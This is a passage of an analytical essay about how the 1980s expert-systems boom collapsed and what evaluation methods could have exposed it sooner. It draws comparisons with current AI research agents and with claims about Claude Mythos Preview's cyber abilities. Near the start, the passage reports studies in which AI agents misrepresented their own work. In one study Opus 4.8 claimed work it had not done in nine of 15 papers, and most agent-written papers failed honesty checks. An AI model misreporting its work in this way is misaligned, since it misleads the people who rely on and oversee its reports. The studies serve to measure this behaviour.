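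Newer models did better but still did not match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, which it had probably learned about in training. Its score is therefore better evidence that it can carry out a known idea than that it can come up with a new one. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly.

Comparing the models with SDPO sets a high bar, because SDPO is a published success and most human researchers given the same computing time would probably not have found anything as good. Without a group of people attempting the same task, the test does not measure how the models compare with a typical researcher.

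### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. One question was about the personalities language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its running costs and further computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

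The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

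The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent.

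Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same faults, which makes it less likely that they came from one particular model or its software.

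Evidence on the other side comes from ordinary peer review, in which the reviewers do not know who wrote a paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a paper written entirely by a system called The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. This was a real advance, but the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues add that the developers of a version of the system entered three papers in a workshop in 2025 and one reached the threshold. If each of three papers had a 30 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass about two times in three.

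### Fifteen questions from working scientists

Lee, Kim and colleagues published a larger test, *Into the Unknown*, in October 2026. Ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. The subjects ranged from quantum computing to plasma physics, so the test covers computational science in general rather than AI research. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, usually because the paper did not match its code or its numbers contradicted the records.

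The table gives the results for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Papers that passed the honesty check, out of 15 | Share of the scientific and reporting criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 74.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 83.6% |

The newest model from each company did best, and honesty improved especially sharply. But GPT-6 Astra also served as the judge and may have favoured its own work. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record. A human scientist might well have failed for the same reason, but Lee and colleagues did not ask any to write a follow-up under the same rules. However, 83 papers also missed scientific targets.

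Lee and colleagues found that in nine of its 15 papers, Opus 4.8 claimed to have done work that it had not, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in the two papers they studied. The set-up may explain part of this difference. In the earlier study, by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent was told to check its assistants' work, and it caught five invented or misreported results before they reached the final draft.

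How much these failures matter for AI research depends on how much of it is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents have beaten experts at tasks that a program can score automatically, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. These tasks have agreed answers, like the ones that suited expert systems. Members of the same team, writing in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick progress on such tasks but doubt that it will lead to explosive progress in AI as a whole. They say they do not know how far leading companies depend on open-ended tasks. Epoch AI has begun to study that question by dividing an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The ratings are its staff's judgements, and measurements from inside the companies would be better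 evidence.

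## How the claims came apart and why correction was slow

Some AI researchers expected a collapse years before it came. At the 1984 panel where he described the field's unease, Drew McDermott also sketched a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme would fail because its self-driving vehicles did not work, and Japan's Fifth Generation project would also fail. Every start-up would close, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund AI. Some people already called this an "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

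McDermott and colleagues published a transcript of the discussion the following year. Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, expected the trouble to start in large companies. Schlumberger, Xerox, Texas Instruments and others had set up AI groups, and many of their members had learned the subject from a book. When these groups produced less than their managers hoped, company presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials that they had spent millions on AI and got nothing. This could happen even if the groups were competent and only needed more time. Schank did not think the press or the public mattered much, because big business had more influence over what the government supported.

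Schank included himself among the people who had promised too much. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him about it, and he had replied that he could do everything he planned within ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them."

Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more reassuring. He expected a shake-out among hardware makers and expert-system companies, but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. He had spent about three years at a naval command where nearly every computing project ran into trouble, and the government had kept buying such systems because a few important ones succeeded. When someone in the audience recalled that DARPA had cut back its speech research in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of a repeat at "nil".

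John McDermott, who wrote R1, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. He thought they would learn what the technology could do and try again. Asked to name successful expert systems other than R1, he said that DEC had four or five others in use, including XSEL, which many sales staff were beginning to use, and IMAX, part of which ran in a manufacturing plant. He also named ACE, CATS1 and the Drilling Advisor from outside DEC, but he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. "I'm told that the systems are getting better," he said. McDermott had co-founded the Carnegie Group and presented these programs as successes in his talks. If he had no figures for them, an ordinary customer was unlikely to find any.

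### What shrank and what kept growing

Ohlander was right about the shake-out. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a review of 1989 in a newsletter edited by the analyst Paul Harmon, dates the decline in the number of tool vendors to 1987 and 1988. Several had gone out of business and others were cutting back. Lisp vendors had realised that very few companies would ever buy their products. Lisp workstations still made up about a fifth of the hardware for expert systems, but customers had bought most of them before 1989, and the newsletter forecast a steady decline in their use.

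Phillips explains that specialised hardware sells at a premium only while it is much faster than general-purpose hardware, and by the late 1980s personal computers ran AI software nearly as well as Lisp machines for far less money. Corporate computing departments also disliked adding another programming language, especially one whose programs did not connect easily to their existing databases. Some software prices fell too. In 1987 the Carnegie Group bought a business-planning program from Palladian, a struggling competitor, for $30,000, moved it to the personal computer and cut its price to $4,000.

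Other parts of the market were still growing, though more slowly than forecasters expected. The table compares the newsletter's forecasts for 1989 with its later estimates for the United States.

| Type of tool | Estimated sales, 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Estimated sales, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, mostly $5,000 to $8,000 | 3,500 copies, $23.5 million | 7,000 copies | 4,500 copies, $30 million |
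| Mainframe | 175 copies, $11 million | 400 copies, $25 million | 237 copies, $22 million |

Revenue from mainframe tools doubled in a year, but forecasts of copies sold, made only a year ahead, were still too high by more than half. One reason was that the forecasts started from too high a figure. The newsletter had originally put 1988 sales of mid-sized tools at 4,500 copies, then found that some of these were European sales. American sales did not reach that number until 1989.

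Longer-term forecasts were off by far more. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reproduces a 1985 projection that total sales in the AI market, including computers and government contracts, would grow from $719 million in 1985 to $4.2 billion in 1990. The projection was less reckless than it looks, because sales of expert systems had roughly doubled every year since 1981, from $4 million to $74 million, and the forecasters assumed slower growth of about 61 per cent a year. They mistakenly treated purchases by a few curious early customers as a sign of what everyone else would buy.

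Phillips reports that actual AI revenue averaged about $400 million, roughly a tenth of that $4.2 billion. The shortfall in expert systems may have been similar. The two types of tool in the table earned $52 million in 1989, while the projection for expert systems that year was $570 million. That projection may also have covered consulting, finished systems and sales abroad.

### Looking for working systems in Britain

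Sales figures do not show whether customers got their systems to work. *Expert systems in UK business*, written by the consultants d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins in the second half of the 1980s, updated a 1984 survey for Britain's Alvey programme. They interviewed people at 15 organisations, including British Petroleum, Rolls-Royce and Unilever. They picked organisations likely to have useful experience, so the sample was better placed to use expert systems than British business as a whole.

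Even there, the most experienced teams had eight to twelve systems in operation, and such teams were rare. A slightly larger group of organisations had two to five. Some famous names in the field had not yet delivered one. Most working systems were simple and had taken three months to two years of one person's time to build.

Several of the expert systems were useful. A British Telecom program of 270 rules helped apprentices repair circuit boards from office telephones. A knowledge engineer built it in 14 weeks, with less than ten days of explanation from an expert, and three repair centres used it. A British Gas program predicted how long the pipes in a new gas well would last before they corroded, cutting a specialist's half-day job to a few minutes. Only the specialist ran the program, and he added his own judgement before passing on the answer, so its failure to account for unusual wells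 did little harm.

Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched published reports instead of visiting companies. They found few accounts of systems "genuinely at work" but noted that other working systems might have gone unreported. Where systems had succeeded, good software practice seemed to matter more than expert-systems technology. A later British survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, also found very little use of expert systems, much of it in routine roles.

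### Gill's follow-up of the 1987 systems

Unlike these surveys, *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) followed the same systems over time. Gill took a catalogue of commercial expert systems compiled in 1987 and gathered detailed information by telephone on an important subset of them. By 1992, most of these had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If the rate of loss was constant, about a fifth of the remaining systems fell out of use each year (0.8⁵ ≈ 1/3).

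The catalogue probably gives too favourable a picture, because a system had to be far enough along for someone to list it as a commercial application, which would have excluded projects that had already failed. Systems whose builders had left were presumably also harder to trace by telephone. But companies replace conventional software too, and without a survival rate for ordinary programs from the same years, it is hard to know how much of the loss was specific to expert systems.

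More surprisingly, Gill concluded that most of the short-lived systems had not failed to meet their technical or economic objectives. They fell out of use mainly for managerial reasons: users did not accept them, their developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. This seriously challenges the usual story that companies abandoned expert systems because they gave bad answers.

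However, meeting a narrow objective is weak evidence of a system's scope. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins dismissed academic warnings that knowledge was hard to get from specialists, since business teams seldom had this problem. But they attributed this to teams avoiding any project where the knowledge was hard to get. Builders who choose easy tasks can meet nearly all their objectives with a technology that would fail at harder tasks.

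Some of Gill's managerial causes may also have had technical roots. A developer's departure matters most when nobody else can understand the rules. Users might reject a program because it was inconvenient, as MYCIN was, or because it had given them foolish advice on an unusual case. Gill's information presumably came largely from people who had built or managed the systems, and they had reason to blame a reorganisation instead of their own work. Interviews with former users and records of the programs' errors would have helped to separate the technical causes from the managerial ones.

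The British evidence nevertheless supports Gill on one point. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that projects tended to wither soon after losing the support of a particular local manager, whom they called the "father" of the team. Some large developments failed chiefly because he was transferred to another job, a reason unrelated to the quality of the rules.

Gill's results therefore make it unlikely that companies abandoned most systems directly because of wrong answers. The results give less support to the broad claims of the early 1980s. Promoters had told companies that they could capture and keep a specialist's knowledge, but most of the systems Gill traced did not last five years.

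### Surveys that found many systems in use

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is much more favourable. It found published records of 440 systems in use. Many had cut the time for a task from days to hours or even seconds, and some companies also reported more consistent decisions and happier customers. Ninety-seven per cent of the papers had appeared since 1986, so companies kept deploying systems after the vendors began to fail. Another survey, *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management*, collected reports of benefits from 74 knowledge engineers, whose jobs depended on such systems.

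The 440 systems are consistent with Gill's finding. A published paper shows only that a system worked when the paper was written, and people seldom publish a second one when the system is switched off. If these systems were abandoned at the rate Gill found, about 290 would have been out of use five years later. The total was also much larger than 440. The Cutter Information Corp. newsletter estimated at the start of 1990 that several hundred medium-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones were working in the United States. Companies kept building new systems as older ones fell out of use, so a count at any one moment could still be high.

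### Rival explanations of the bust

In 2018 the Computer History Museum brought founders and analysts of the industry together to discuss why it had declined. They disagreed, and each explanation fits some parts of the decline better than others.

Cheaper hardware explains the fall of Lisp machines well, but not the slow spread of expert systems in Britain, where most business systems already ran on British shells for personal computers. Harmon told the meeting that the markets for mainframe and personal-computer tools had declined at about the same time as the rest, which also suggests a broader cause. He had been more optimistic in 1990, when his newsletter predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be "even better".

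Government money explains some of the American companies' troubles. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. He came to see this as an illusion, because federal spending had distorted the founders' idea of the market and the buyers were all early adopters. Phillips adds that DARPA began cutting its research spending in the late 1980s, and that companies used to government contracts found it hard to serve ordinary businesses. In 1992 the Carnegie Group lost its defence business, which had brought in 40 per cent of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its employees.

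These accounts do not support Schank's prediction that angry companies would turn the government against AI. In Phillips's account, government cuts hurt the companies instead. The Defense Department also had good experiences with AI. Brian McCune, who built systems for it, recalled a 1989 discussion about whether to end all AI funding. The argument for continuing was that one logistics application had saved enough to pay for 25 years of AI research. Ohlander was at least partly right that a few large successes would protect the field.

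Upkeep and scarce skills account for more of the losses inside companies. Feigenbaum told the meeting that maintaining DEC's configuration system cost $2.7 million a year in 1987, and relayed a comment from the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in Japan: "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Lenat, who had advised Inference, said customers turned off most of its shell's features because they did not understand them. *AI memories*, the recollections of an analyst who had worked with the vendors, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules among the industry's technical problems, along with the inability to learn from large amounts of data.

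Resistance inside companies made this worse. Research departments bought expert-system shells to experiment with, but the departments that ran a company's main computers feared anything new that might break them. Feigenbaum recalled trying to move IntelliCorp's product from Shell's research group into the company's everyday computing. The manager in charge thought putting Lisp on the company's machine was crazy. His reaction was understandable, since a failure could have cost the company a great deal and got him fired.

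There is less direct evidence that brittleness caused systems to be abandoned. Hardly anyone at the 2018 meeting mentioned it, and Gill's findings suggest other causes. But brittleness may have limited which systems companies were willing to build. A program that cannot detect when a problem is beyond its limits is tolerable when a corrosion specialist checks every answer, but much less so when it replaces the specialist. This would help explain why so many working systems were small assistants and why the market for more ambitious ones never appeared.

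Part of the apparent decline was a change of name. As early as the 1984 panel, an employee of a large company said that his group was dropping the terms "AI" and "expert systems". Gaines describes how rule-based techniques became part of ordinary databases and business software, where nobody called them intelligent. Feigenbaum recalled that Oracle employees at one of his mid-1980s tutorials decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could put the technology into their own product. Surveys about "expert systems" would have missed such uses.

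This absorption was a success, but for a more modest technology than promoters had described. Harmon told the 2018 meeting that the companies selling "business rules" in the 2000s mostly worked with procedures that a bank or government office had already written down. They did not have to extract specialists' unspoken knowledge, which was the difficult part of the original promise.

### Why the correction took years

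Gill had to wait until 1992 to measure how many of 1987's expert systems had survived five years, and his article appeared three years after that. People could have learned much sooner that many projects never reached regular use, but the companies that had bought the systems held that information and had little reason to publish it.

Secrecy hid successes as well as failures. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had to give up on counting British systems because companies had become more secretive since 1984. Companies said less about a project the closer it came to giving them a competitive advantage. The consultants suspected that this skewed their own survey towards simple systems. Secrecy also let companies believe they were ahead of the rest of their industry, since they could not see what their competitors had done.

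At the 2018 meeting, Denny Brown of Teknowledge gave the example of a program the company had built for General Motors' finance arm to detect fraud and mismanagement at car dealerships. Shortly before testing was due, a dealership went bankrupt at a cost of $8 million. The team ran the unfinished program on the dealership's old accounts, and it detected the problem in records from about a year before the bankruptcy. This is one case, examined after the event, so it does not show how many healthy dealerships the program would have flagged. The result would still have been far better evidence for a buyer than a Wine Advisor, but Teknowledge was not allowed to talk about it.

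A public record of both successes and failures would have helped honest vendors. Without one, outsiders heard mostly good news. A company might announce a new AI group or a promising prototype, but it had no reason to announce two years later that people had stopped using the program. Many vendors that had readily given Harmon's newsletter their sales figures in earlier years were very reluctant to do so for 1989, partly because several of them had had a bad year. The newsletter admitted that its methods were "less than scientific" and that its past estimates had usually turned out a little high.

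Researchers could have filled some of the gaps, but many of them now owned part of a company, and this affected which questions they had time to pursue. A founder who spent a year finding out how many customers had abandoned his product would have damaged his company by publishing the answer. Not everyone with a financial interest kept quiet. Schank had already started a company when he told newcomers that it was wrong to think a doctorate meant "building another expert system". He also complained that researchers at conferences gave slick talks as though everything were solved and no longer argued in public about unsolved problems.

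Journalists were poorly placed to check the companies' claims. Phillips writes that company executives did not want to slow down publicity that brought them customers and investors. The coverage was also inconsistent. In 1985 alone, newspapers and magazines warned of a return to the hype of the 1950s, declared AI out of favour with investors, and then listed it among the areas most likely to grow fast. A manager who read this coverage would have learned about market sentiment but very little about whether the systems worked.

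Schank thought the press was irrelevant, while Phillips believes it helped create and then destroy the industry. Phillips has the better case about the industry's companies, since several used the excitement to sell shares to the public. Local managers probably mattered more than headlines in the abandonment of systems inside companies.

Publishers were also slow to react. Gaines counted the books in a large university library with "expert systems" in the title and found that the number grew fastest between 1986 and 1992. Many new titles were still appearing in 1990, when the technology's best-known vendors had been in trouble for two or three years.

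### An outside review of Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders now check some claims much faster. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it described as a "leap" in the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), Anthropic gave a few major technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first.

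This put critics in an awkward position. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The sceptic objected that outsiders could not test the model and did not know what part people had played in its discoveries. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom others had accused of being too alarmist about the model, gave even odds that its abilities had been overstated in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

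A government body did have access. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones and was significantly better at simulated attacks that required many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and split Anthropic's claim into two parts, one about finding weaknesses in programs and one about writing attacks that exploit them. For the second part, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three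 months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models because they were looking at scores from an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and a large search with an older model might also have found many more weaknesses than usual. In curl, which had been heavily checked and already scanned with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in writing attacks, but that its advantage in finding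 weaknesses was probably mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses mattered.

That review appeared about nine weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and it corrected both people who had dismissed the model and people who had accepted the whole claim. Expert-system buyers had no comparable review. Epoch AI could work quickly because it asked how well a model did on tests, which someone can answer in days, while Gill asked whether companies still used their systems five years later.

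### What companies still keep to themselves

The review also depended on what companies chose to publish. Epoch AI took many of its scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on their own models. One set of scores came from a security firm's internal benchmark, and Epoch AI could not confirm how the firm had run it. No public benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code was hard enough to separate the best models, and Anthropic had not released its own benchmark, which came closest.

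Anthropic and its partners could settle much of the remaining doubt by running an older model and Mythos Preview on the same code with the same budget, then publishing how many real weaknesses and false alarms each reported. They have a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness until someone has fixed it, but that reason does not apply to the totals or to how much money and staff time the work took.

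Regulators can obtain evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, a rule it set out in a 1984 policy statement. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its program performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

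A case from 2025 is closer to the problem of test scores. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text that it advertised as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found it 53 per cent accurate on general writing, and that its training had prepared it only for academic writing. It was therefore little better than chance for buyers who wanted to check blog posts or advertisements.

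The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with what companies tell investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the SEC found that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. A year later the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. According to the SEC, he told them that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors did most of the work by hand.

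These cases involved small companies and statements that investigators could compare with a record or a test. Regulators would find it much harder to act against a forecast or a consultant who says a technology is "ready". A company that reports a true benchmark score but omits less flattering ones is also harder to act against than one that invents a figure, although a misleading omission can still break the law.

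Neither agency routinely collects the information Gill wanted. A company that stops using an AI system usually has no duty to tell anyone unless the decision matters to its investors. A researcher who wanted to know how many of this year's systems will still be in use in five years would have to list them now and call their owners in 2031.

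## Evaluation practices that would have shown the gap earlier

Developers of expert systems could have found most of the gap between their test results and their claims by using methods already in print. The MYCIN team laid out a full sequence of tests in *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe. The sequence goes back to a 1975 discussion by Shortliffe and Davis, several years before companies began to sell expert systems.

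### Nine steps from design to release

The team divided the life of an expert system into nine steps:

1. Design the system and state its long-range goals.
2. Build a prototype to show that the design can work.
3. Refine it on informal test cases, with comments from experts and users.
4. Formally test the quality of its decisions.
5. Formally test whether the intended users accept it.
6. Run it for an extended period in one setting.
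7. Study whether it is useful on a large scale.
8. Change the program so that other sites can run it.
9. Release it, with firm plans for keeping it up to date.

The team reported that many systems never got beyond step 3. Only a few, chiefly MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, had reached step 4, and "essentially no expert systems" had gone through a formal test at step 5. The count at step 4 was generous, since PROSPECTOR's test measured how closely its models agreed with their own designers. But the team did not mention XCON, which DEC had tested on 50 recent orders in 1979 before putting it into use.

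The team wrote that at step 2 it was enough to show that the prototype could handle a few special cases. A sales demonstration such as Teknowledge's Wine Advisor provided about that much evidence, but companies were already selling the products as if they had reached step 9.

The order of the steps matters because each test rules out one explanation for a later failure. If a program has passed step 4 and users still reject it, the cause is probably its speed, its wording or the keyboard rather than its advice. Gill's survey of abandoned systems could not separate technical from managerial causes this way, because few of the systems would have had a step 4 result.

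### Advice already in print by 1984

The team told designers to state at the outset what would count as success and how they would measure it, and said that many ignored the question. It concluded from its own three studies that evaluators should not know which advice comes from a computer and that human experts should take the same test.

It also recommended sensitivity analysis, which means changing one part of a system slightly to see whether the results change. Clancey and Cooper had done this with MYCIN's certainty factors and found that the program's decisions on the meningitis cases hardly changed over a wide range of values. The exact numbers specialists had supplied therefore mattered much less than which rules the knowledge base contained. A buyer could have concluded that missing rules were a bigger danger than badly weighted ones.

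The team advised rerunning the stored cases after each correction, because a new rule can make previously correct answers wrong.

Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, wanted testers to examine a program's intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer. He also warned against the "superhuman human" fallacy, presumably the mistake of holding a program to a standard that no physician meets. The MYCIN team's early target of 90 per cent approval may have been an example. Chandrasekaran also proposed using the structure of a program's reasoning to estimate whether its approach would still work in a larger domain.

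The MYCIN team was less sure that the reasoning mattered. It had never meant MYCIN to imitate a physician's thinking, and many designers were content if the advice was good. That is reasonable for the cases in a test, but inspecting MYCIN's reasoning could have revealed the gap that caused its failure on cholera, which its final answers on meningitis could not.

### Cases in the order they arrive

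Testing a system on consecutive cases, or on a random sample, checks whether its score represents the work it will meet in use. DEC's 50 orders were a test of this kind, and XCON's score on them was a good guide to its accuracy in the factories.

Yu and colleagues had a good reason to include hard cases in the last MYCIN study, but not to use only hard cases. They expected evaluators to agree more often on routine cases, which would have made the scores more informative.

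The evaluators' time was the scarce resource, but the team could have used it differently. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same prescription had a correlation of only about 0.18, judging by how often they agreed. If k evaluators judge each of n patients, the standard error of an approval rate p is then roughly

√[p(1 − p)/n × (0.18 + 0.82/k)]

MYCIN's 65 per cent, based on ten patients with eight evaluators each, has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Forty patients with two evaluators each would have required the same 80 case readings and reduced the standard error to just under 6 points. The Stanford physicians would have had to prescribe for four times as many patients, although the team could have divided the extra cases among more physicians.

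Consecutive cases from one hospital can still mislead. In 1971 a team in Leeds tried a diagnostic program on 304 patients who arrived with acute abdominal pain over 11 months. The program was statistical, not an expert system. It compared each patient with records of earlier ones using Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Its most probable diagnosis was right for 91.8 per cent of patients, against 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor who saw each one.

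The program did much worse outside Leeds. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, where its accuracy ranged from 48 to 59 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the clinicians. One possible reason is that the program depended on what doctors observed and typed in, as PROSPECTOR depended on its geologists. Testing at a second hospital would have been a much better check on claims based on the Leeds result than testing more patients at Leeds.

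Breast screening is a current example. In studies where radiologists read a prepared set of mammograms, AI clearly outperformed them. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives pooled scores of 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for the radiologists, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when researchers compared AI with the original readings of mammograms from women screened consecutively, it performed about as well as the radiologists had. The prepared sets therefore made AI look better relative to radiologists than it was in ordinary screening.

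### Cases just outside the scope

Trying systems on cases outside their intended scope would have been the easiest of the missing tests. McCarthy found MYCIN's cholera failure with little more than a guest account and some medical knowledge. If MYCIN had given confident but inadequate advice in a third of such cases, ten test cases would have had a 98 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure. The team could have asked a physician from another specialty to write the cases, and reported the results beside the meningitis scores.

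Tests for unexpected failures would not have changed the main finding of the meningitis study, but readers would have learned from them when to ignore the program. Testers of language models now look for such failures systematically, but no public benchmark covers the unusual cases in one company's work.

### Trials with the intended users

By 1984 researchers had run a large randomised trial of advice from a computer with hand-written rules. *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984) describes the trial, which took place in a general medicine clinic whose computer held part of each patient's record. Physicians had written 1,490 rules, about three times as many as MYCIN had, to detect when a patient was due for care such as a vaccine or a cancer test. The researchers randomly assigned the clinic's doctors to receive the computer's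 reminders or not.

In a two-year study of 12,467 patients, the 61 trainee doctors who received reminders acted on 49 per cent of the indications the computer found, while the 54 who received none acted on 29 per cent. Clement McDonald had published a smaller randomised study, *Use of a Computer to Detect and Respond to Clinical Events*, in 1976. The reminders required much less expertise than MYCIN's advice, but doctors got them without having to type anything.

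The Leeds abdominal-pain program had an even larger field trial in Britain, involving more than 250 doctors in eight centres. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients seen before hospitals installed the system with 12,662 seen afterwards. The first doctor's diagnosis was right for 45.6 per cent of patients before and 65.3 per cent after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.92 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

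In four of the centres, some doctors received only the structured paper form for recording a patient's symptoms, while others received the form and a computer. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent with the form alone and to 64.8 per cent with both, so more than half of the improvement came with the form. This comparison was the most useful part of the design, and a vendor would have had little reason to make it.

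Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, went further and argued that future work should concentrate on structured forms and on feedback to doctors about their results, rather than on the computer. He considered the program less accurate than clinicians and complained that it lacked "common sense". But a program can be less accurate than its users and still help them by suggesting something they had overlooked, and Adams and colleagues found that doctors with a computer did better than those with only a form. Most of the trial compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes in the hospitals may also have contributed to the difference.

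The trial was affordable. Each centre needed £2,500 for hardware, £500 a year for upkeep and, in some places, about £3,000 a year for a part-time assistant. Over two years that comes to at most £9,500 per centre, or £76,000 for all eight, excluding the doctors' time and the central analysis. At mid-1980s exchange rates, that total was less than the price of two copies of IntelliCorp's KEE shell.

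MYCIN's slow computer would have made a trial harder. But its builders could have put a terminal on one ward, counted the consultations, and learned within weeks whether physicians would really avoid it.

*Effects of Computer-based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Clinician Performance* (1994), a review of 28 such controlled trials published since 1974, found the weakest results for the most ambitious programs, those that diagnosed disease. Clinicians performed better with the computer in only one of five studies of diagnosis, but in three of four on drug doses, four of six on reminders for preventive care and seven of nine on checking the quality of treatment. Only three of the ten studies that measured patients' health found a significant improvement. The numbers are small and the studies varied in quality, but an investor who had seen similar results in 1984 might have put less money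 into diagnostic programs and more into reminders for preventive care.

Well after the boom, vendors were still making claims before testing them. Hunt, Haynes and colleagues (1998) noted at the start of *Effects of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Physician Performance* that many vendors said their systems could directly improve clinical decisions, and argued that such claims needed careful trials.

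### Follow-up and a public register

The abdominal-pain program also shows that a follow-up can be informative within a year. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the program on a trial basis in 1987, encouraged by good reports from elsewhere. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reported that only two of them still used it routinely twelve months later. The article appeared six years after the districts introduced the program, although this result was available after one.

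A researcher could have tracked commercial expert systems just as quickly by listing 200 working systems in 1987 and telephoning their owners in 1988. If systems fell out of use at the steady rate that Gill's figures imply, about a fifth a year, the researcher would have found roughly 40 no longer running. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly loss would have been about 15 to 26 per cent. Readers of *The Rise of the Expert Company*, published in 1988, could then have compared its success stories with a survival rate.

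A public register would have made such calls much easier. It would have needed only each system's name, task, owner and date of first routine use, and a yearly note on whether people still used it. Companies would have resisted, since many treated their systems as secrets. But the Alvey programme in Britain and Strategic Computing in the United States could have made an entry a condition of funding, and even a register limited to publicly funded projects would have been better than the suppliers' counts.

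The table brings together what each practice could have tested in the 1980s.

| Practice | Claim it would have tested | Feasible and affordable then? | Probable result | When the fact became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
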